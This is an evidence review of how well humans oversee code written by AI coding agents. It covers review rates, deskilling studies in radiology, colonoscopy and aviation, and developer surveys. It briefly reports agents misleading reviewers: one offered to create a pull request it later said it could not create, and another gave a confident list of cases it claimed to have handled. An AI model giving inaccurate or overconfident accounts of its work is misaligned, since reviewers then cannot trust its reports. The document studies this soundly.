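The way the clinics organize the work helps too. In MASAI, two radiologists still read the riskiest mammograms, and difficult cases can go to a meeting. Most of the trial's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. When they recall a woman, further tests show whether they were right, so they learn which of the AI's warnings deserve attention. The trial found 20% more cancers with AI in its first analysis and 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback from the follow-up tests may have strengthened the radiologists' trust in the AI.

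Lång and colleagues warn, however, that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much over time, and MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months. The AI's performance can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system in British clinics without letting it affect care, the incoming mammograms differed enough from earlier ones that the system's threshold needed adjusting. Brady and colleagues recommend that clinics keep checking an AI system's accuracy after they introduce it.

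### What a software team lacks

Reading a screening mammogram is a bounded task. The radiologist usually checks four images for one disease and decides whether to recall the woman. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. A code reviewer may have to look for any kind of defect, and the evidence may be in a file that the pull request doesn't touch, as in the refund example. A pull request is also harder for an AI reviewer to reduce to a single risk score, because a change can be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another.

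Code review also differs from these trials because a coding agent introduces the defects that reviewers look for, whereas the screening AI had no part in causing the cancers. If the AI reviewer uses the same model as the agent or a similar one, it may miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

Software teams have no equivalent of the cancer registries that reveal radiologists' misses. When a program fails, someone may repair it without finding out which change caused the failure or who approved it. If a defect gives a few customers two refunds and they don't report it, it may never be counted as a miss. Even a team that traced its failures more carefully would have few to study. The study by Lehman and colleagues included 3,159 cancers. A team that knows of 20 serious defects and caught half of them can conclude only that its true detection rate is probably between 30% and 70%.

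Results also take time. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results appeared in early 2026. The trial could wait because it was testing one version of one AI system. If a software company waited three years to learn how well its engineers supervise an agent, it would have replaced that agent long before the results arrived. But the company has faster options that radiologists lack. It can run the program, undo a bad change, and plant defects without harming anyone.

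The most important difference is that the radiologists in MASAI kept reading mammograms without AI, while engineers who only direct agents no longer write code themselves. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to use AI, so they did about half of their sessions unaided. Even in the AI group, they searched the images themselves before turning on the AI's marks. The trial therefore shows how well AI works alongside people who regularly do the whole task without it. It can't show how they would do after years of reading only with AI, and a study of colonoscopy gives some reason to worry.

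## Studies of whether skill fades when people stop doing the task

The colonoscopy study suggests that doctors can lose a skill by relying on AI. The worry about code reviewers is broader and combines three claims that each need their own evidence: people who never practice a task don't acquire the skill, people who stop practicing lose it, and people who get worse at writing code also get worse at judging it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a novice never acquires the skill. Neither would harm code review much if people could judge code well without being able to write it.

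### Learning to program with AI

The best-known experiment on programmers concerns learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. The first task was to write a timer that kept ticking while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web, but only half could use an AI chat assistant, which saw their code and could write the full solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

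Anthropic, which funded the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). People with AI were only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with about 25, although four of the 26 people without it never finished the second task.

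The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. This comparison is tentative because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance and the quiz had only 14 questions. Their explanation is plausible, though. Both groups read plenty of Trio code, but the typical person without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. Some of those errors could be fixed only by learning how Trio works. If the pattern holds more widely, an engineer reviewing the refund feature might be able to follow what every line does and still not see how it could fail.

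Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
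| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked questions might have learned more anyway. The two people in the last row are still interesting because they also had the AI write the code, but then worked at understanding it. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. Perhaps writing code teaches people mainly by forcing them to solve problems. If so, studying finished code closely enough could teach them some of the same things.

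More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, people with AI scored lower on average than people without it, so never-skilling affects experienced programmers too. An engineer who stopped writing code last year may remember everything about the old payment software but learn very little about its replacement.

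In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but points out that they also complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task breaks even by completing a third more tasks. But knowledge doesn't simply add up across tasks, so engineers who merge eight times as much code aren't necessarily learning far more than they used to. An engineer might make ten quick changes to payment software without learning that it resends requests, then discover this during one frustrating afternoon of debugging. Goedecke also suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase by hand, though an engineer who works faster with AI may know something about more parts of it.

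Goedecke also objects that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old at the time, and was a chatbot rather than a coding agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that edited their files, and the others with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

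Everyone then had to extend their program, for example by adding a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better because they started with better code. Among people whose first programs were equally good, the agent's users did worse. An engineer who inherits good code from an agent may therefore cope for a while without understanding it well.

Both experiments ended within a couple of hours, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, a practice record that looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among people who had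 qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice and keep those who use it to practice better.

A 6% difference is small, but it could understate the loss of skill, since nobody supervises Codeforces contests and some users may have relied on AI there too. It could also reflect differences between people that have nothing to do with AI.

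AI help may also make people less willing to persist with a hard problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. Those who had received AI help did worse once they had to work alone, and were more likely to give up. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension rather than programming, but reviewers also need persistence to trace a suspected problem through several files.

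### Two colonoscopy studies with different answers

Testing whether a skill fades requires people who already have it, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors guide a camera through the bowel and look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

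Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at Polish centers that had introduced this software. The doctors used it for only some patients, and the researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Allowing for chance, a rough calculation from these numbers puts the true fall between 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points.

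Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
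| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later ones | While doctors used AI on other patients | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors' unaided rate | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors' unaided rate | Not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

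The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software (39.5%), but the gain didn't clearly last. Their rate without the software was higher afterward than before, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The increase almost disappears after adjusting for such differences.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several problems that critics have found with the Polish study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can find. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from a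 single before-and-after comparison.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Its researchers planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The experienced doctors easily exceeded that, but the inexperienced ones did only 476 in the last phase, and one of them did 14. Even for the experienced doctors, the true final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, given the margin of error. A fall as large as the Polish one, to about 22%, lies just outside that range. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it provides little evidence either way about a loss of two or three points.

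The study might also have missed a loss of skill at finding small growths, since it did not count polyps under 5 mm. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from finding small adenomas, so doctors might be most likely to rely on it for those.

Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors' performance drops while they are still using the software on other patients and recovers once the software is removed. The experienced doctors averaged about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which was enough to get back into the habit of searching. If a few dozen procedures can restore performance, the problem may not be skill loss. The Polish doctors may have remembered how to find an adenoma but searched less thoroughly, as people do when they have learned to expect a prompt.

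That would be little reassurance for a software company, because its reviewers would have the agents available all the time, which resembles the Polish study more than the last phase of the Norwegian one. But all of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, and they steered the camera and looked at the screen themselves even with the software on. Engineers who only direct agents have given up far more of the original task, so we can't learn from either study how quickly they would lose the ability to do it or how long they would need to regain it.

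### What pilots forgot

In 1971, Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, had them stop flying entirely for four months, and then tested them again. The trainees' control of the aircraft had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

Most airline pilots still fly, but mainly by supervising an aircraft that largely flies itself, which is closer to the position of an engineer with a coding agent. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the system that tells them how to steer turned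 off. Most could still fly that way, with some lapses. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had earlier compared airline pilots' manual handling with their recent flying experience. They also found some rustiness, but few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

The pilots did worse at navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which all of them had learned to do but none still practiced. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no mistakes. The serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was or decide what had to happen next. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental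 picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but when the altimeter or heading indicator was faulty, about a third didn't check the other instruments. Twelve of the 16 followed the bad altimeter away from their assigned altitude. A rusty reviewer might likewise notice that the refund code looks odd but never open the file that would explain it.

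Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually follow what the flight computer is doing keep their navigation skills, while those who set it and stop paying attention lose them. If so, a reviewer who follows an agent's reasoning closely might keep more of their skill than one who waits for the tests to pass.

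That reading is hopeful, and it rests on only 16 pilots. Inattentive pilots would probably make more mistakes in the simulator even if they had lost no skill. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so Casner and colleagues inferred the decline from their errors and lack of practice rather than measuring it. The 1971 experiment did measure a decline, but in people who had only just learned to fly by instruments. Still, both studies point to the same abilities as fragile, and reviewing code relies mostly on those abilities. Handling the controls is probably most like remembering exactly how to write a command, which an engineer can look up in seconds. Looking things up helps much less with keeping the whole system in mind or diagnosing a fault.

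People can use some tools for decades without getting worse at the underlying task. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation saw their spatial memory decline more steeply over three years. A student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, whereas a coding agent, like satellite navigation, makes many of the decisions that would have kept the user in practice.

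### Does judging code depend on writing it?

If engineers who direct agents gradually forget how to write code, they may also get worse at reviewing it. That depends on how closely the two skills are connected, and most research on the connection has studied beginners.

Education researchers distinguish between three correlated skills: tracing code (working out step by step what it does), explaining its purpose, and writing it. In 2012, Laurie Murphy and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how well students write code and how well they explain it in plain English, according to *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022). But good students tend to do well at everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that either skill supports the other.

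The order in which students learn these skills is somewhat reassuring. They generally learn to trace code first, then to explain it, then to write it. *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024), which analyzed students' scores on five programming skills, also found that tracing comes before writing, and that writing and explaining become more dependent on each other as students improve. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) argues that writing code you can read requires the ability to read code. If writing depends on reading, an engineer could lose the ability to write code but still be able to read it, much as someone may understand a foreign language long after they have stopped speaking it.

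Practicing one skill can also improve another. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) gives the example of students who get better at writing code by practicing tracing. The worry about reviewers depends on the opposite effect, that writing code keeps people good at reading it, and these studies provide much less evidence about that. They also follow people who are learning, and people don't necessarily lose skills in the reverse of the order they acquired them.

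Two findings suggest a connection between skill at writing code and skill at reviewing it. Braz and colleagues found that developers who said they thought about security flaws while writing code were more likely to find some of the flaws planted in the experiments. Balepur and colleagues found that students who did well on a quiz about web programming later understood their own programs better, even if an agent had written them. Strong and weak students produced equally accurate programs with the agent, so accuracy didn't reveal a difference in understanding that would matter to a reviewer. But the quiz tested tracing and concepts as well as writing, so the result can't show which of these abilities helped.

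Finding a defect also takes some knowledge of what can go wrong. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue that developers used to pick up this knowledge by accident while solving problems, and that agents remove those chances to learn. They present an argument and a prototype, but have not yet tested the prototype on users.

### Editors, inspectors and people who direct agents

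Many people judge work they couldn't produce. An editor can tell that a novel drags in the middle without being able to write a better one, and a building inspector can find dangerous wiring without having wired a house in 20 years. Radiologists don't make the images they read. If these people do their jobs well, it seems strange to require code reviewers to keep writing code.

Building inspectors, radiologists and editors practice judging all the time, usually without a machine first telling them that everything is fine. Inspectors know much of what to look for because building codes list it. The radiologists in the MASAI trial also got feedback from follow-up tests. Editors get vaguer feedback, but an attentive reader can spot a dull chapter more easily than a missing check in code. Code reviewers might do just as well as inspectors if they read a lot of code, look for specific faults and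 find out what they missed, but they don't get that practice by skimming an agent's summary and approving the change.

Engineers can also learn from directing agents. An engineer who hands out work across the whole shop's software may learn how orders, refunds and payments fit together, which someone who spends a month writing one function may not. The engineer may also learn which mistakes a particular agent tends to make. Yao notes that people who delegate a task can still learn by reviewing and criticizing the result, and describes two studies in which some people worked better without AI after having used it. In one, experienced patent lawyers who had used AI for three months outperformed a comparison group on a later task without it, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. In the other, when an AI assistant went down, call-center workers who had been using it still handled chats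 faster than they had before they got it.

The lawyers and call-center workers were still doing the task themselves with AI's help, so their results are better evidence about engineers who write code with an assistant than about those who have stopped writing it. The difference between senior and junior lawyers does suggest that people learn more from an AI's work if they already know enough to criticize it.

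### How much of this evidence comes from programmers

Programmers who rely on AI learn less from a new task, at least in experiments lasting an hour or two with a quiz immediately afterwards. How they use AI seems to matter a great deal, but the evidence for this comes only from small, self-selected groups. Never-skilling is the only one of the three claims with controlled evidence from programmers.

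The evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already had is much weaker. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) lists skill atrophy among the documented effects of AI-assisted programming, but Margondai and colleagues find only usage data and self-reports for software engineering, with "causal evidence pending". Part of the disagreement may come from loose use of the word "atrophy". For example, Mehra and colleagues cite the Trio experiment in support of skill atrophy, but its participants had never used Trio before, so they had no skill in it to lose.

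*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but asked how they perceived their work and productivity. Detecting skill loss would require testing them, because engineers may feel as capable as ever while their agents do the parts they have forgotten. For now, the case that engineers are losing skill is based on evidence from pilots, one disputed study of endoscopists, and the general observation that people forget what they don't use. This makes some loss likely, but doesn't establish how much or how soon.

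The link from writing code to reviewing it has the least direct support. The studies of students show that the two skills are related, but the only correlation relevant to professional reviewers comes from people who nearly all still programmed. A company could test the link by having some of its engineers keep writing code by hand while others only direct agents, then giving both groups the same changes with planted defects to review after six months. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 40% one, the test would need about 385 chances to catch a defect in each group, or 39 engineers with ten defects each. In practice, it would need more engineers because some are much better reviewers than others, but the largest software companies employ thousands.

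## How agent-written code is reviewed in practice: records, surveys and first-hand accounts

Short of such a test, the best evidence comes from ordinary work. GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, stores pull requests with their comments and approvals, so researchers can count how often people respond to an agent's work. Other researchers have asked reviewers what they do. Reviewers say they trust agents' code less than people's and want more evidence before approving it, but in the GitHub records, many pull requests from agents show no sign that anyone read them.

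Neither source shows what share of defects reviewers notice, because nobody knows how many defects there were. The records are mainly evidence about whether someone read a change and whether anything happened afterwards.

### Two answers about unreviewed pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular code repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been commented on only by AI reviewers, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

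Those figures don't show how the same projects treat code written by people, so the researchers also looked at the repositories for which they had pull requests from both agents and people.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
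| Only AI reviewers | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Only people | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing only 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people.

The 61% comes mostly from the other repositories. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 pull requests by agents, of which 74% had no recorded review and only 10% had any human participation. Some of these repositories may belong to one person who directs an agent and merges whatever it produces, with nobody else to review it. The 61% would then reflect who uses agents more than how reviewers treat them, so it wouldn't be evidence that reviewers approve agents' code without checking it. The lack of review would still be a concern for people who use the software.

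"No recorded review" includes changes that a maintainer read carefully and merged without comment. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these from changes the maintainer merged without opening, so they counted both as no review.

The form of human participation differed more than the amount. People reviewed 17% of human-written pull requests with no AI reviewer involved, compared with 6% of agent-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding commands to AI tools and other automated systems, people left an average of 1.4 comments on each agent-written pull request they took part in and 2.4 on each human-written one. These averages still include remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me".

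A reviewer who gives a command may still have read the code carefully. Someone who notices that the refund feature never checks for an earlier payment might explain the problem to a colleague but simply tell an agent to add the check. But a reviewer who saw a red warning and told the agent to remove it could leave the same kind of comment, and the classification doesn't separate the two. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

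### Longer changes with fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues studied projects closer to the work of the leading AI companies. Their data cover 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI in the open. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. They looked only at merged pull requests and counted one as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. An approval without comments counts as a review, which partly explains why their review rates are so much higher than the other study's.

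| | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| Highest-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The table gives comments only for changes that a person reviewed. In a typical month of the later period, the review rate was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use than for those without. This gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were 78% in June 2026. The lower rate therefore seems to come mainly from repositories that merge many pull requests per regular contributor.

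The last row of the table covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" but selected them by volume alone and didn't check whether agents had written the code. The fall to 20% is partly due to a change in which repositories are in the data. Among repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' merged pull requests in June 2026.

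Across all three groups, the share of merged pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the highest-volume accounts, it was 77% in both periods. Those accounts produced about 5% of merged pull requests in the first period and 15% in the second. The overall decline therefore comes almost entirely from a small number of accounts that submit a lot of code and get little review.

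By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level on pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% on those with it. Much of this drop comes from longer pull requests rather than reduced attention. Based on the monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average one with detected AI use had about 770. Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not AI use was detected.

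The count per thousand lines is still useful because a longer change has more places where reviewers could miss a defect. People in the experiment by Baum and colleagues missed a larger share of the defects in large changes than in a small one. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. If agents lead people to submit more of those files, the rate can fall even if reviewers examine the important code as closely as before.

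The group without detected AI use is also a poor proxy for human-written code. The researchers looked for marks such as an agent's name in the record of a change, but OpenAI's Codex leaves none by default when run from the command line. They found marks in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period and treat this as a minimum. The two groups may look similar partly because agents wrote much of the code in both.

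### Conversations with agents

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of changed code from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. In 6,519 of them, a person was reviewing an agent's code. Those conversations were 11.8% longer on average than those where people reviewed each other's code (roughly 2.0 comments compared with 1.8), but more discussion doesn't necessarily mean a closer review.

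One reason is that agents reply to reviewers' comments. In a 16-turn exchange that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but when asked about it later, said it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer eventually complained that it should have said so before offering. A reviewer can spend time on an exchange like this without examining any code.

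Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. In 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, they tried to understand the code, for instance by asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for agent-written code. They more often told agents what to do without asking a question or naming a weakness (33% compared with 12%). They may have found that agents' explanations aren't very useful, or they may not have cared how the code came about as long as it changed. But asking questions is one way to uncover something like the double refund.

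Reviewers' first comments on agents' code don't seem to have been unusually ineffective in this study. A related code change followed 47.6% of conversations about human-written code and only 17.5% of those about agents' code, but the lower figure leaves out changes made in conversations that continued past the reviewer's first comments, so it understates how often changes followed. About a third of the conversations with agents ended after those first comments, and roughly half of these led to a change, much the same as for human-written code. Changes became less common as the other conversations went on, so agents' replies may well have wasted effort.

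Private companies' records appear to conflict with the sparser comments on GitHub. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer and drew more comments after the firms adopted agents. Companies can pay reviewers and require approval before merging, whereas open-source maintainers often review in their spare time. The measures also differ, since a review can draw more comments while the number per thousand lines falls. A rise in comments is also weak evidence of human attention unless the count separates people from AI reviewers. In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests.

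### Whether more bugs get through

If agents' code is reviewed too lightly, more bugs should turn up in it after it is merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, taken from the same popular Python projects and the same periods. The study divided each project's use of agents into four stages. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug in every stage, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was very small.

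Finding the change that introduced a bug is hard to automate. The researchers looked for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then used software to trace the repaired lines back to whoever had last altered them. In an outside test, that software found 67% of the changes that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced one.

Errors like these can hide a real difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 human-written changes introduce a bug, compared with 150 of every 1,000 from agents. With the accuracy from the outside test, the software would blame about 172 of the human-written changes:

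100 × 0.67 = 67 guilty, and 67 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 172 blamed in total

The other 105 flagged changes are sound, or about 12% of the 900 sound changes. If the software wrongly flags the same share of agents' sound changes, it will flag about 200 of their changes in total. The data would then show agents introducing only 16% more bugs, when the true figure is 50%. The result is decent evidence against a very large difference but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

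Agents also had easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that people used them mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that projects were most likely to merge agents' work on tasks such as automated builds and documentation, where a spelling correction can't cause a software bug. The study also includes only merged pull requests, so reviewers had already had a chance to reject or repair the worst ones. Low defect rates could mean that agents write good code, that reviewers catch the bad code, or both.

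Most merged changes from agents apparently needed little repair. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a study by Peralta and colleagues, who read 717 pull requests written by agents and found that only 15% of the merged ones had needed feedback or corrections from a person. Only 36% of the rejected ones were rejected because the agent did the task wrong, so a rejection often doesn't mean that a reviewer found a defect. Another study they describe, by Popescu and colleagues, covered about 110,000 pull requests and found that projects kept agents' code less often than human-written code and rewrote it more. That might be a delayed sign of poor quality, or people might feel freer to throw away code that took them so little effort.

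The data on bugs end in November 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, and people now give them harder work, so the results could now be better or worse.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some changes are too large for anyone to review in the usual way. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

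Suppose that the new version is about as long as the old one and that someone reads it at 220 lines an hour, the pace that participants in the experiment by Baum and colleagues chose for a small change. Then:

535,000 ÷ 220 ≈ 2,430 hours, or about 304 eight-hour days

In the 11 days available, one person working eight hours a day would have read about 19,000 lines, or less than 4% of the program. A company could have hired 28 people to read it all in time, but only if it could find that many who knew the system. Even at 1,230 lines an hour, the fastest pace in that experiment, a single reader would have needed almost 40 hours a day to finish in time.

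Line-by-line reading may have been the wrong way to check this project. When someone translates a program from one language to another, the old version shows what the new one should do, and people can run both and compare the results. The refund feature has no older version to compare with. An agent could write a thousand new features as quickly as it translated Bun, but somebody would have to decide what correct behavior is for each one.

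### What reviewers say about their own reviewing

Reviewers say they are wary of agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same or similar questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
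|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust before reading | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they can't check part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and make a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
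| Work through complicated logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers are sensible, because passing the tests proves less if an agent wrote them, and blocking a doubtful change is wiser than merging it with a note that nobody will read. Of the 158 respondents who said in their own words that AI-written changes were harder to approve, about 40% mentioned that the agent might not know enough about the rest of the project, and 27% mentioned the amount of code.

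But some of the answers seem inconsistent. Compared with human-written code, more people said they rely on their own reasoning to approve AI-written code, yet fewer said they work through its logic in their heads. About half said they scrutinize AI-written code more strictly, but respondents named no more methods of checking it, about three for each kind of code. They may apply each method with more care, but the survey can't confirm this because it asked people to rank activities by time spent, not to report how many minutes each took. In an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, participants also said they read code more thoroughly when it was labeled as AI-written, but their eye movements didn't clearly support this.

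The survey also probably reached unusually conscientious reviewers. Rahman and colleagues found some of their invitees by searching for developers who had posted at least one review comment in projects that use agents, which excludes anyone who merges agents' work without commenting. They had nearly 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, and 261 people responded. People who care about careful review were presumably more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it.

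Developers reported less caution with their own agents' code in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them working software engineers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle mistakes, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

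These developers were checking code they had requested themselves, so a colleague might still have caught what they missed, but only 21% named review by a colleague as one of the ways they checked such code. When one person works with an agent and merges the result, as may be common in the repositories with no human-written pull requests, the reading these developers describe could be the only human review.

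About half of the developers with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with about one in nine of those with up to seven years. Judging by the percentages, 21 of the 29 people who read everything were in the more experienced group. They learned to program long before coding agents existed, so the survey can't show whether today's beginners will read as carefully after eight years of working with agents.

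Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their usual AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find the relevant code in a program they had finished minutes earlier. Two developers had typed almost no code but still found their way around quickly, because their teams had given the agent detailed instructions that forced it to arrange code in a familiar way. That is mildly encouraging for engineers who only direct agents, although an engineer can know where the refund code is and still not notice that it lacks a check.

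Some developers described how their own checking had failed. One only skimmed a change before merging it because the AI had supplied a tidy list of the unusual cases it claimed to have handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Another submitted code that an AI had mostly written and then couldn't tell a reviewer why it was structured that way. A third had doubts about some code but accepted it to avoid wasting the money already spent on generating it.

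### Engineers who have stopped reading

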